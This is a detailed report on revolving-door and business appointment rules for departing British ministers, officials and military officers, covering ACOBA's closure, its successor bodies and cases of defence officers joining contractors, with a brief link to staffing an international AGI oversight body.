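# Cooling-off and business appointment rules in the United Kingdom, France and Japan, and their lessons for an international AGI body

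## What is a cooling-off rule, and what is it meant to prevent?

A cooling-off rule limits the work that ministers, officials and military officers may do for a set time after they leave public office. Governments aim such rules at the revolving door, the movement of people between public office and the firms that the office regulates, funds or buys from. By 2025 three quarters of the countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had cooling-off periods in their regulations, up from 70 per cent three years earlier, according to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026). Britain, France and Japan all have such rules, but they differ over who decides and what happens to a person who ignores the decision.

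Few people propose to stop all movement between government and industry. *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023), by the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK, says this movement carries useful knowledge in both directions, and cites Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which put government and private supply-chain specialists in one team. The economists Brezis and Weiss (1997) point out that officials who oversee an industry pick up skills worth more in that industry than anywhere else. Taking a job there therefore does not prove corruption, and a ban wastes those skills. But a firm can have different reasons for hiring the same person. U4 (2014), a research centre on corruption, distinguishes firms that hire former regulators to become more productive from firms that hire them to get hold of public resources.

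### Four risks in one job offer

Suppose an official named Ruth runs a tender for coastal radar. She helps to write the specification, reads the price schedules of all three bidders and recommends a winner. A year after the minister signs the contract, the winning company offers her a senior job at twice her salary.

The job may be a reward for Ruth's recommendation, with or without a prior understanding between her and the company. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains that when a minister leaves, British reviewers look for grounds to suspect that the employer made the offer because of decisions the minister took in office.

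Ruth may also have favoured the company because she hoped for a job there, even if nobody at the company had ever mentioned one. The harm would then happen while she was still in post. The OECD's *Public Integrity and Post-Public Employment* (2007) criticises the phrase "post-public employment" on these grounds. Transparency International UK calls it "going soft" when regulators write or enforce lax rules to signal sympathy with an industry that might hire them. In a similar case in 2017, a product manager at the US Department of Defense was looking for work with Amazon and other firms while working on a large cloud-computing contract. The department's inspector general found that the official had hidden the job talks with Amazon and lied about them, according to HSToday, an American security news site. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

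Ruth has also seen the losing bidders' prices, and she may know what the ministry plans to buy next. The British government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) list both kinds of knowledge, commercially sensitive facts about competitors and unannounced policy, as sources of improper advantage. Some uses of this knowledge are crimes, such as insider dealing or breaking official secrets law. Transparency International UK worries more about the grey area short of crime, where a company hires someone for a general sense of what government is about to do.

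Finally, Ruth has contacts. Her old colleagues will answer her calls, and they may unknowingly give her arguments more weight than a stranger's. Employers sometimes say openly that they value such contacts. When Philip Hammond, a former British finance minister, joined the advisory board of the bank OakNorth, its co-founder praised his "connectivity with finance ministers and business leaders in other countries", as Transparency International UK records.

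A former official can also use contacts and knowledge together. If there were a dispute over the radar contract and Ruth negotiated for the company against her old ministry, she would be switching sides. *Preventing and Managing Conflicts of Interest in the Public Sector* (2021), a guide that the World Bank, the OECD and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime wrote for the G20 countries, treats switching sides as a separate problem.

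Ruth may have done nothing wrong. The best radar may have won, and the company may need someone who understands radar. But losing bidders and other outsiders who see only the contract and the job cannot tell whether the contract was awarded corruptly. The stated aim of the British rules is therefore to avoid "reasonable concerns", a test that does not require proof of misconduct.

### The tools

The cooling-off period is the whole time after leaving office during which some jobs or activities are off limits. Governments can use several restrictions during this period and in the months before an official leaves.

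| Tool | What it requires | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on negotiating for jobs while in office | The official may not discuss employment with a firm affected by her current work | Favours done in hope of a job |
| Disclosure | The official reports job talks and offers, and after leaving reports new posts | Favours done in hope of a job; hidden rewards |
| Prior approval | The person asks a ministry or an independent body before accepting a job | All four, if the reviewer can refuse or set terms |
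| Waiting period | The person may not start the new job at all until a set date | Use of confidential knowledge; to a lesser degree, contacts |
| Lobbying ban | The person may not try to influence government for the new employer during a set time | Use of contacts |
| Conditions | The person may take the job but must stay out of certain work, such as dealings with the old department | Use of confidential knowledge and contacts |

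Disclosure works only if somebody acts on it. Under the OECD principles that the G20 guide reprints, officials who have decided to take an outside job should, where feasible, give up any current duties that affect the future employer, and should have an exit interview before they leave. The ethics guidance *Seeking employment and post government restrictions* (2024) describes a stricter rule for American officials working on a tender. They must report any job contact with a bidder, even if they reject it immediately, and must stop working on the tender if they do not reject it. Under such a rule, if Ruth had discussed a job with a bidder, she would have had to report the conversation and either reject the job or stop working on the tender. The rule would not have applied if she had only hoped for a job, because there would have been no contact to report.

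A lobbying ban covers less than its name suggests. The British definition covers communication with government meant to influence a decision, a policy or the award of a contract or grant. Ruth could fully obey the ban and still tell her new colleagues whom to call and what to say. Transparency International UK wants the rules to forbid such advice too. A ban on lobbying one's own government also doesn't restrict the use of contacts abroad, which OakNorth's co-founder singled out.

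Conditions are even harder to police, because Ruth would be following them inside a private company. The OECD found that only 14 per cent of its members track whether former ministers move into sectors they once regulated, and only 17 per cent do so for senior officials. Some governments therefore put duties on other people too. Australian guidance quoted in the G20 guide suggests a contract clause barring the winning bidder from hiring the officials who managed the tender. The OECD principles also forbid serving officials from giving anyone special access, including former colleagues.

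### What a delay can and cannot do

The waiting period is the most visible of these tools. Transparency International EU's *Access all areas* gives the usual reasoning that conflicts of interest and close ties to former colleagues weaken with time. If Ruth has to wait two years, the losing bidders will probably have changed their prices by then, the ministry may have published the plans she knew about, and some of the people who owed her a favour will have moved on. Some knowledge stays sensitive for longer. The weak points of a radar stay secret for as long as the radar is in use, and for classified material the G20 guide recommends a restriction that lasts for life or until the information becomes public.

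A promised reward does not lose value with time. If the company has promised Ruth a job, it can hire her as easily in two years as today.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains how a firm and an official can rely on an unwritten promise of a future job. (Regulatory capture is when a public body serves the firms it oversees instead of the public.) In each round of the paper's model, a firm seeks permission to make a product that may be unsafe, and an official looks for evidence of danger. An official who finds some may be able to hide it. The firm cannot sign a contract that rewards hiding evidence, so the official has to trust the firm to keep its promise. That trust is reasonable because hiring is public. Officials still at the agency can see whether lenient predecessors got good jobs, so a firm that broke its promise to one official would lose the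 goodwill of those who came later. A bribe has to stay secret, so later officials cannot use it to judge whether the firm keeps its promises. The arrangement works only if the firm is patient and deals with the agency repeatedly.

Their algebra also shows what delay does to the bargain. Let *w* be the value of the job that a lenient official gets, *u* the value of the job she could have had anyway, and *c* the cost to her of hiding the evidence. Leaving aside any bonus the agency pays for honest reports, she hides it if *w* − *c* is at least *u*. A delay that applies to every departing official divides the value of both jobs by 1 + γ, where γ grows with the length of the delay. The condition becomes:

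*w* − *u* ≥ (1 + γ)*c*

So the firm can still buy her silence, but it has to pay more. If hiding the evidence costs £50,000 and she discounts future money by 5 per cent a year, the firm's job must be worth £50,000 more than her alternative with no delay, and about £55,000 more with a two-year delay. A longer wait, or one with no other income, would raise the price further. In the model, a long enough delay does deter capture, because there is a limit to what any firm will pay.

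De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that a delay does more good if it applies only to officials whose reports suited the firm. In the same example, if the honest alternative is worth £200,000 and an official who reports the danger can take it up at once, the firm's job has to be worth about £76,000 more. Under such a rule, Ruth would have to wait before joining the company she chose but could join a losing bidder immediately. Somebody must be able to tell which decisions favoured whom, though, and that is much harder with ten years of advice on what kind of radar the country needs than with a single tender.

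### Why defence and security differ

An official who buys office furniture can leave government for any number of firms she has never dealt with, but a specialist in missile guidance has far fewer possible employers. Hartley (2018), in *Knowns and unknowns*, observes that governments are the major or only buyers of arms, and that their purchases shape the size of the industry and decide which firms survive. There are also few suppliers, and Smith, in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, writes that they have considerable political power. Transparency International's *Defence Industry Influence on European Policy Agendas* (2021) adds that the state is both the main customer of these firms and their main regulator. When a handful of companies deal with one ministry for decades, their relationship with it comes very close to the patient, repeated kind in which De Chiara and Schwarz expect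 unspoken promises to hold.

Competitive bidding might expose a favour, but it is often missing in defence. Pyman (2008) notes that most countries outlaw contracts without it but make exceptions in defence, often in broad terms, for emergencies and the national interest. When only one company was considered, there is no losing bidder to complain. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can see. When Germany drew up a defence white paper more openly than before, officials moved the technical details into confidential annexes, and Transparency International concluded that there was more transparency but less information.

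Secrecy also keeps what officials know useful for longer. Large weapons programmes run for many years, so a departing official's knowledge of them can easily remain useful after a cooling-off period of one or two years. Those who leave are often young enough to use it. Armed forces retire many officers in their forties and fifties, with a decade or more of working life ahead of them. Some have skills, such as submarine acoustics, that hardly anyone but a contractor will pay for. A long waiting period that would barely affect a retiring civil servant can prevent such an officer from having a second career.

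Transparency International UK examined 604 jobs on which departing British ministers, advisers and senior officials had sought official advice between January 2017 and June 2022. The new job overlapped with the person's government brief in 29 per cent of all cases and in 81 per cent of the 48 defence cases. Campaign Against Arms Trade (2024), a group opposed to the industry, reports that more than 40 per cent of the most senior people who left the British defence ministry between 2010 and 2021 went to arms or security firms, including a clear majority of those who had worked most closely with the industry in procurement. In the United States, Stars and Stripes (2023) cites a count by Congress's audit office that found 14 large contractors employed 1,700 former senior or acquisition officials in 2019. These figures don't distinguish hiring in return for favours from hiring for expertise, since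 the overlap would be much the same if every officer were honest and only contractors wanted officers' skills. They do show that people leaving defence posts ordinarily join firms they have dealt with, so a rule that treats such moves as rare exceptions will either block most of them or allow most of them. The OECD's *Post-Public Employment* (2010) surveyed 30 countries and found that most had basic standards, but few had tailored them to regulators or procurement officials.

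Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Any international body set up to build, license or inspect the most capable systems would face the same problem, because AI companies hire most of the people able to judge them. The body would have to recruit from the firms it oversees, and would lose staff to them.

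## How does the United Kingdom vet the jobs its ministers and officials take on leaving?

The United Kingdom vets these jobs by giving advice. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, is responsible for the Business Appointment Rules, which require people leaving office to apply before they take certain jobs. In more senior cases, an independent body recommends whether the person should take the job and on what terms. Its advice has no basis in law, and much of the debate about the system over the past decade has been about what should happen to people who ignore it.

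The rules cover ministers and Crown servants, who include civil servants, diplomats, military officers and intelligence staff. Under the guidance to the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, former senior officers and intelligence staff deal with their own departments about new jobs.

### One application, grade by grade

Suppose Ruth, an official who ran a tender for coastal radar, is offered a job by the company that won it. How the offer is vetted depends on her grade.

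Suppose she is a deputy director, the lowest grade of the Senior Civil Service. For two years after her last paid day, she has to apply only if her case matches one of seven triggers in the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. Three concern her last two years in government: whether she worked on policy affecting the company or knew of unannounced plans that would affect it, whether she took decisions affecting it, and whether she had any official dealings with it. The fourth covers repeated dealings with the company at any point in her career, and the fifth covers access to its competitors' commercial secrets. The sixth covers jobs that involve lobbying the government, and the seventh covers consultancy in a field where she recently dealt with outside organisations.

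Several of these triggers apply to Ruth. Even if she had moved to fisheries policy three years ago, she would have to apply, because she has seen the losing bidders' prices and that trigger has no time limit. But under the rules, departing officials must work out for themselves whether to apply, with help from the personnel department if they are in doubt.

The official fills in a form, a manager in her reporting line countersigns it, and her own ministry decides. If the case is especially sensitive, the ministry consults the secretary of state, the minister in charge. It can approve the job, approve it with conditions or make her wait. If it plans to restrict her, it must first offer her a conversation, and it must tell the prospective employer about any conditions. Apart from the duty to keep government information confidential, no restriction can last more than two years from her last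 paid day. An official who joins a contractor eighteen months after leaving will therefore be free of conditions six months later.

At this level, Ruth's colleagues judge her case. They know the tender better than any outsider could, but they may like her, and some may hope for a similar job one day. Below the Senior Civil Service, the same triggers apply and the ministry again decides, but the rules normally run for only one year. A department can extend that to two years for a particular post if it has an exceptional reason.

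If Ruth were a director general, the second-highest grade, she would have to apply before taking any job, even an unpaid one, within two years of leaving. Her ministry would pass the form to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body whose older task is making sure the government recruits officials on merit. According to the Institute for Government, a panel of commissioners would consider the case. The Commission would then advise the prime minister, who makes the decision. For officials of the Scottish and Welsh governments, the first minister decides.

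Her approval would normally come with a two-year lobbying ban. The Commission can relax the ban, for instance to allow communication with government that is an integral part of the employer's normal business. For a charity that might mean an occasional meeting, but a radar company that sells mainly to the state talks to officials all the time, so the exception could remove most of Ruth's ban.

The Civil Service Commission's other standard conditions, listed in its *BARs Policy Review* (2026), bar a former official from ever using privileged information from government and from working on bids for new government contracts. Ruth could not help the company win the next radar contract, but the condition on bids would not by itself stop her from running the contract she had awarded. To prevent that, the Commission would have to add another condition, such as a ban on commercial dealings with her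 old ministry.

A permanent secretary, the official who heads a ministry, goes through the same process and must also wait at least three months before starting a job. The Commission can advise waiving the wait if the job raises no question of propriety, or lengthening it to as much as two years. If it thinks two years would not be enough, it can add that it considers the job unsuitable, but the prime minister can still allow it.

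Under the rules, the department should first look for other work for a leaver who faces a waiting period. If there is none, it can consider compensation after consulting the Cabinet Office, but the leaver has no right to it.

Former ministers apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus. The prime minister appoints him, and he also advises on ministers' conduct in office. The ministerial code, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, requires them to ask about every job for two years after leaving office and to follow his advice, so nobody makes a separate decision once he has given it. The annual report of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) describes two levels of scrutiny. Level 1 covers unpaid posts and other low-risk roles, and needs only a short form. Level 2 covers everything else, including plans to set up a consultancy. In a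 Level 2 case, the applicant's former department checks their account of past dealings with the employer and suggests conditions, and Magnus then weighs the risks. At both levels, the applicant sees a draft of the advice, can add information and must agree to follow the advice. Magnus publishes the final letter once the person announces or starts the job.

The standard conditions for ministers resemble those for officials, but the one on contracts is wider. It bars former ministers from advising on any bid or contract, new or existing, that is directly related to the government's work. Magnus can also ask former ministers not to approach potential customers they met only through their ministerial role, and this can include contacts abroad.

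| Who is leaving | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need an application | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Two years | All | Independent Adviser | No separate decision; the code requires ministers to follow the advice |
| Permanent secretary | Two years, including a wait of at least three months | All | Civil Service Commission | Prime minister |
| Director general | Two years | All | Civil Service Commission | Prime minister |
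| Special adviser (a minister's political aide) of equal rank to a director general | Two years | All except jobs with the adviser's party | Civil Service Commission | Permanent secretary of the old department |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | Those that match a trigger | Own department | Own department |
| Official below those grades | Normally one year | Those that match a trigger | Own department | Own department |

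### ACOBA and its critics

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the senior cases for fifty years. It started in 1975 with the jobs officials took on leaving, and the government extended its work to ministers in 1995. Its members came from the public and private sectors, and some were politicians. Among civil servants, it advised only on permanent secretaries and directors general, while ministries handled everyone below them. Transparency International UK examined 604 cases, or about 110 a year.

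ACOBA could recommend a delay or conditions, and in exceptional cases it could call a job unsuitable, but it could not stop anyone from taking the job. Lord Pickles, a Conservative former cabinet minister who chaired the committee from 2020 to 2025, called it "toothless".

The committee had few powers to investigate a former minister who took a job without applying to it first. The Institute for Government explains that it could note the breach and set out the facts to ministers in the Cabinet Office, who then decided what to do and might belong to the same party as the offender. The committee did not normally accept applications made after the minister had taken the job. A minister who never applied therefore got some bad publicity but avoided the lobbying ban and other conditions that could follow an application made on time.

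The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's management of the Business Appointment Rules* (2017), a report to Parliament by the government's auditor, found that no department had assurance that former civil servants complied with their conditions, which can last up to two years after they leave. Most departments thought compliance was the leavers' own responsibility. The small number of breaches that became public is therefore poor evidence that people obeyed the rules.

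The Greensill affair of 2021 exposed gaps in the rules' coverage that better enforcement would not have closed. David Cameron, who had stepped down as prime minister in July 2016, began advising the finance company Greensill Capital in 2018, just after his two years under the rules had run out. In 2020 he messaged ministers and officials asking them to let the company into a pandemic lending scheme. Bill Crothers, once the government's head of procurement, had started working part-time for Greensill while he was still a civil servant, with the Cabinet Office's approval. He never applied to ACOBA, whose remit covered only jobs taken after leaving government.

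In evidence on the affair, Transparency International UK called for a statutory body with the powers and resources to enforce the rules and to check how ministries applied them to their own staff. The government asked a lawyer, Nigel Boardman, to review the affair. His report, *Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance*, recommended, among other things, that bidders disclose in tender documents any ex-ministers working for them. Such a rule would put the duty on the bidder and would still apply after a cooling-off period had ended.

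### A ban that never reached the rules

The same year, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advised the government on ethics, reviewed the whole system. Its report, *Standards Matter 2*, named the Business Appointment Rules and ACOBA among four areas that needed significant reform. Its most radical proposal was an outright two-year ban on leavers joining a company if they had held "significant and direct responsibility" for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to it (quoted in Transparency International UK, 2026). The committee also wanted ACOBA and departments to be able to ban lobbying for up to five years.

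ACOBA could already recommend a two-year wait, but it had to find a reason for one in each case. Under the proposal, Ruth's responsibility for the tender would have been reason enough. A ban is also much easier to check than a condition, since anybody can find out whether Ruth works for the company. That is a considerable advantage when no department could say whether its leavers were complying.

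But the ban would still have required judgement. Ruth recommended a winner and a minister signed the contract, so lawyers could argue over which of them had "significant and direct" responsibility. A company that had promised Ruth a reward could still have paid it in the third year. The ban would also have stopped many honest moves. In defence, where Transparency International UK found that four in five new jobs overlapped with the person's old brief, it might have blocked the usual second career for two years. The rules, by contrast, start from the principle that people with experience of government should be free to move into other sectors unless there is a good reason to stop them.

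Rishi Sunak's government responded in 2023, two years after the Greensill affair, with the Cabinet Office's *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government*. The government promised to spell out the rules in civil service contracts, so that recruits would know from the start what they could do on leaving. The Institute for Government notes that the next government did not say whether it had changed the contracts. Neither the two-year ban nor the five-year lobbying ban became part of the rules, and the version in force since October 2025 still leaves each case to the adviser's judgement.

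### Closing the committee

In June 2025 Lord Pickles told MPs that ACOBA was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless" (Markson, 2025). On 21 July Keir Starmer's government announced that it would close the committee. In the ministerial statement, the government linked the decision to a wider review of public bodies, in which it meant to close or merge any whose separate existence it could not strongly justify (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

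Pickles complained that the committee had no power, but the government mostly wanted a faster system. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge, wrote to the Civil Service Commission that applicants were waiting weeks or months for a decision and that this put people off government jobs. According to Markson, McFadden also expected a quicker process to reduce breaches, because people would have less reason to avoid it. He asked for a shorter process for low-risk work such as journalism and academia, which would leave more time for difficult cases. He also wanted the Commission to consider late applications from people who admitted their mistake and agreed to follow the process, since refusing to look at them left rule-breakers free of conditions.

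This last change addresses an absurdity, but applicants have less reason to apply on time if late applications receive the same conditions. Under the published rules, departments still do not normally accept retrospective applications, but the head of the Commission told ministers in February that it had adopted a method for considering them (Stuart, 2026).

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) closed on 13 October 2025. In its last notice, ACOBA (2025) directed former ministers to the Independent Adviser, and the most senior officials and special advisers to the Civil Service Commission. *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system* (Markson, 2025) reported that politicians would no longer help advise on officials' jobs. The Commission now also audits how departments handle cases in the lower grades, which an official's own colleagues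 decide. ACOBA had given no advice on those cases.

Alex Burghart, the Conservative spokesman on the Cabinet Office, objected to the split, arguing that the Commission exists to protect an impartial civil service that recruits on merit, while special advisers are political appointees who get their jobs without competition. Isabel Doverty, who chaired ACOBA for its last six months, wrote to MPs on her final day that restructuring was not enough. She called for simpler and stronger rules and more commitment from departments (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*).

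Ministers did gain one new reason to comply. McFadden had said that the government would ask former ministers who seriously breached the appointment rules to repay their severance pay. The prime minister reissued the ministerial code with changes to severance pay on the day ACOBA closed, according to Thomas-Symonds (2025), by then the minister for the Cabinet Office. But severance is three months' ministerial salary, which a well-paid company job could soon replace, and the Institute for Government points out that nobody can force a former minister to repay it without new legislation.

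### The successors' first figures

Magnus considered 61 applications between 13 October 2025 and 31 March 2026. Seven had arrived while ACOBA was winding down. The other 54 included 18 at Level 1 and 36 at Level 2, and all but one got provisional advice within 20 working days. Provisional advice took an average of 3.5 working days for Level 1 and 14.9 for Level 2, including the time departments took to respond.

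The Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025) records the first 20 officials' cases by the end of November, and the Commission had published 21 by late February. Stuart reported that it was handling Level 1 cases in about 8 working days and Level 2 cases in 11, but that applications also spent time with other bodies, 19 days for Level 1 and 41 for Level 2. The ministers' figures may not cover quite the same stages, but the difference is large and suggests that most of the delay for officials occurs outside the Commission. Stuart asked ministers for help with these delays because long waits can discourage people from applying.

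The new bodies have largely worked as quickly as the government asked, at least in the parts of the process they control. It is harder to judge whether they are stricter, because Magnus's report gives no count of the jobs he advised against, the waiting periods he recommended or the breaches he found. If a former minister ignores his advice, Magnus writes a letter, generally publishes it and may inform the prime minister. These powers are similar to the ones that earned ACOBA its reputation for weakness.

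Magnus has an advantage over the old committee because he already deals with ministers while they are in office. At least once a year they confirm in writing that they accept the appointment rules, and he can use his regular conversations with them to explain what they will have to do on leaving. That ought to prevent breaches caused by ignorance. By February the Commission had made first contact with 14 departments and the Scottish Government, and it planned full audits from April. Those audits could begin to fill the gap that the National Audit Office found in 2017, but only if they cover what leavers do in their new jobs as well as how departments process forms.

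### Should there be penalties?

In March 2026 Starmer asked another new body, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, to look at the rules. His government was in trouble over Peter Mandelson, whom he had appointed and then sacked as ambassador to Washington, and the affair had raised wider questions about private access to ministers. The Commission had taken over the members and duties of the Committee on Standards in Public Life in October 2025. It advises on standards in general and, as Thomas-Symonds told Parliament, cannot open investigations or take complaints.

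Its report, published on 9 July, made 37 recommendations on lobbying, post-government jobs and financial disclosure. It accepted that the lack of meaningful sanctions was a weakness of the appointment rules. According to Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, the two main remedies are for the Cabinet Office to explore penalties for breaches, including for companies that hire people who break the rules, and for the government to publish a central register of serious breaches that names both the person and the employer.

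The Commission's wording on penalties is cautious, partly because witnesses told it that legal experts thought the rules would be unenforceable unless the government was prepared to use criminal sanctions. Few governments would want to prosecute a retired official for joining a company without permission. The Commission also feared that a legally enforceable system could deter talented people from joining the public sector, and that a more punitive one could weaken the civil service. It was much more specific about lobbying, and suggested raising the maximum fine for breaking the lobbying register's rules from £7,500 to about £75,000.

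*The lobbying review* (2026), a response by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, doubts that naming people will deter them and asks the government to consider stronger penalties with legal force. It also rejects the worry about recruitment, saying that the government arguably should not employ people whom fair and clear rules put off. This is persuasive about penalties, since a recruit who means to obey the rules has little to fear from them. But delay and uncertainty, which McFadden had complained about, affect honest applicants too. A system with heavier penalties could still put off fewer good people if it gave quick, predictable answers.

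Penalties for employers are the more promising half of the proposal. A former official may care little about a critical letter, but a company that sells to the government has future contracts to protect and lawyers who can check whether a new recruit has permission. Departments already have to tell employers about any conditions, so a company could hardly claim not to know them. The threat would be strongest in defence, where the state is the main customer, and weak against firms that do no business with the British government, such as a foreign bank. Even the register would add some pressure on employers, since the adviser's published letters are addressed to the individual who broke the rules.

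The Civil Service Commission meanwhile announced its own review in April, in *Advising on exits* (2026), covering only civil servants and special advisers. The Commission asked the public whether the rules focus on the right risks, whether the conditions are suitable and whether sanctions or contractual obligations could make people comply. The consultation closed on 1 July, and the Commission planned to finish the review by autumn, after its first audits of departments. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*, a comment from November, presents reform of the rules as part of opening up the civil service to people from outside.

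When the Ethics and Integrity Commission reported, Starmer was about to leave office, and the decision fell to his successor, Andy Burnham. In *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*, Durrant urged him to act at the start of his premiership, before the daily work of governing made changes harder. Changes to the lobbying register would need an act of Parliament, but ministers could amend the appointment rules themselves, as they have before. In October the Commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum on standards reform had slowed and that the government risked losing the chance for major improvements. On 24 November Geoghegan (2026) published *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*, in which Phil Brickell, a Labour MP who used to do anti-corruption work in the financial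 sector, complained that his own party's government had still not responded to the report after more than four months.

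## Who checks British officers and intelligence officials who join contractors?

The Ministry of Defence now oversees the jobs that military personnel take after leaving the forces, according to the Institute for Government. These personnel fall outside the remit of the Civil Service Commission, which took over ACOBA's work on senior civil servants.

The change affects only the top ranks. The armed forces grade senior officers by stars. A brigadier or commodore has one, a major general or rear admiral two, a lieutenant general three and a full general four. The Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) sets out who approves the jobs they take after leaving.

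| Rank | Who approves the job | Independent check before October 2025 | Independent check since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one star | A manager two levels up | None | None |
| One and two stars | A resource or finance director | None | None |
| Three and four stars | A minister | ACOBA | Non-executive chair of the ministry's audit committee |

If Ruth had run the radar tender as a naval commodore, a finance director in her own ministry would decide her case, just as before the reform. For a three-star officer, ACOBA used to advise the minister alongside the permanent secretary and an internal panel. The permanent secretary and the panel still advise, and the chair of the audit committee now provides what the ministry calls "independent assurance".

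A non-executive chair has no career in the ministry to protect. But the chair sits on the Defence Board, which the defence secretary leads, and one person now does what several outsiders used to do. The ministry does not explain in its report whether the chair sees every case or what happens if the chair disagrees with a minister. According to the same report, the government's internal auditors rated the ministry "limited" for 2025–26 because its controls were mostly well designed but not consistently monitored. That rating covers the whole department, but conditions on former officers are also controls that have no effect unless somebody monitors them.

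ACOBA could not block a job either, but it could embarrass the ministry. Civil Service World's *Watchdog rebukes former Ministry of Defence HR chief over move* reports that the committee refused to approve a job with a forces charity because it was announced before the committee had given its advice. The committee then published its correspondence with the ministry's permanent secretary. No outside body now has that role for officers, though the Civil Service Commission has it for civilians such as Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary until May 2025. The Commission's *Lincoln, Paul* records that it advised him on his wish to chair a group of security suppliers and published its letter.

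Markson reports that Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, had warned MPs that splitting up the system could lead to unequal treatment of the people under the rules, and had asked for openness about how each body would handle and report on applications. A companion letter to the head of the Cabinet Office appeared on the government's website on 12 October 2025 and later disappeared. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Advisory Committee on Business Appointments* (2025), a minister said the letter had been published in error.

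### What the ministry still publishes

The Ministry of Defence still publishes advice on its most senior officers. On the same day in March 2026, it released a *Business Appointment Application* (2026) for Lieutenant General Sir Charles Stickland and a *Business Appointment Application* (2026) for Vice Admiral Guy Robinson. Stickland, a former chief of joint operations, wanted to advise AeroMed Group, an American supplier of aircraft components. Robinson was joining the management consultancy Oaklin. Both men received two-year limits on lobbying and on advice about defence contracts. Robinson also had to stay out of any matter he had handled in his last post, at a NATO headquarters.

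The conditions are as strict as many that ACOBA set, but the ministry explains its reasoning less fully. In both letters, it says it took account of ACOBA's past advice on officers joining "investment firms", though neither company is described as one. Officials seem to have reused a paragraph from another case. Neither letter mentions the chair of the audit committee, so readers cannot tell what the independent assurance involved.

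The Ministry of Defence publishes a quarterly list for one- and two-star officers and civilians of similar grade. It gives each person's old post, new job and conditions, but no reasons. *MOD business appointment rules* (2025), which covers July to September 2025, and *MOD business appointment rules* (2026), which covers the following three months, name 18 people in total. None had to observe a waiting period. Twelve started work within ten days of their official leaving date, including five who started before it.

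Officers can leave their last post months before they leave the service, which helps explain why some join a contractor before their service ends. Air Commodore Matthew Bressani left his post in October 2025 and joined Lockheed Martin UK in December, ten weeks before his service formally ended. The ministry asked him not to contribute to the company's strategy until the government had published its Defence Investment Plan, which it did in June 2026. Lieutenant General Sir Nick Borton, a more senior officer whose case went to ACOBA, left his post in June 2024 and joined the same company the following January, according to ACOBA's *Borton, Nick*.

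The conditions in the lists usually bar leavers from lobbying and from advising on the ministry's contracts for twelve months, although the rules allow two years at these grades. Some conditions are hard to reconcile with the new job. Major General Gerald Ewart-Brookes became "Bid Capture Director" at the logistics arm of Unipart on the day he left. For a year, he could not advise any company on a bid relating directly to the ministry's work. He may have worked on bids to other customers, but the entry does not explain how he and Unipart would keep the two kinds of bid separate.

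### A hundred and six approvals

The ministry approved all 106 applications it considered over three financial years and recorded no breaches, according to Prospect's *The defence industry’s revolving door* (2026). Some approvals came with conditions.

This does not prove that the ministry is lax, because some people may drop a doubtful application after talking informally with personnel staff, and conditions can deal with many risks. But 106 is a small number for a ministry with about 1,000 people in its senior grades, counting civilians, officers and the heads of its agencies. Below three-star rank, people apply only if they think one of the triggers fits their case, and nobody publishes a count of those who joined contractors without applying. The lists can also omit an approved job if the person doesn't report starting it. In a note to its *MOD business appointment rules index*, the Ministry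 of Defence says that one quarter in 2024 is empty because nobody had notified it of taking up a job it had already ruled on.

The absence of breaches is even weaker evidence, because the National Audit Office found that departments knew little about compliance. Prospect cites a Times report that a former army brigadier attended meetings with the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems in the weeks after leaving the army. Elbit was pursuing a major British military contract, and the brigadier was in a cooling-off period that should have kept him out of such work.

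Prospect also reviewed almost ten years of filings from ACOBA, the ministry and other departments, and found more than 120 applications from senior officers, officials and politicians for paid work in the defence sector. BAE Systems, which builds the navy's frigates, had hired 18 of them and Babcock 13. Large suppliers would probably hire the most people from this group whether they were paying for favours or for expertise. Helsing, a young German company that wants to sell drones to Britain, is a more informative case. It has hired two former ministers, a former chief of the defence staff and a former special adviser to the ministry. The adviser left government in August 2023, joined the company in November and returned to the ministry with his new employer the following February for what was recorded as "routine industry engagement". Prospect found no evidence that he broke any rule.

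### Two officers and one drone company

General Sir Patrick Sanders, who headed the British Army until June 2024, asked ACOBA in 2025 about becoming a part-time, paid adviser to STARK, a company that makes attack drones and software for controlling several at once. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), one of its last letters, shows how the committee weighed his request.

ACOBA thought it unlikely that anyone would see the job as a reward. STARK was founded only as Sanders was leaving, he had never met its staff while in office, and the ministry had no relationship with the company. The committee was more concerned about his knowledge, because he had overseen the army's requirements for tactical drones like those STARK sells. But he had not dealt with suppliers' prices, more than a year had passed since he led the army, and a new government had published its own defence review.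 The committee also reasoned that AI was developing so quickly that his knowledge was going out of date.

ACOBA let Sanders take the job at STARK on condition that he did not advise the company on the British defence market until two years after his last day of service. He also could not deal with the British government on its behalf or use his contacts in NATO governments to win it business. At the ministry's suggestion, ACOBA added a ban on advice about British funding for other countries' defence programmes. STARK wrote the conditions into his contract, which requires him to tell the company's top lawyer if anyone asks him to do something that might breach them. His appointment was public by October 2025, and the time-limited conditions run out on 31 December 2026.

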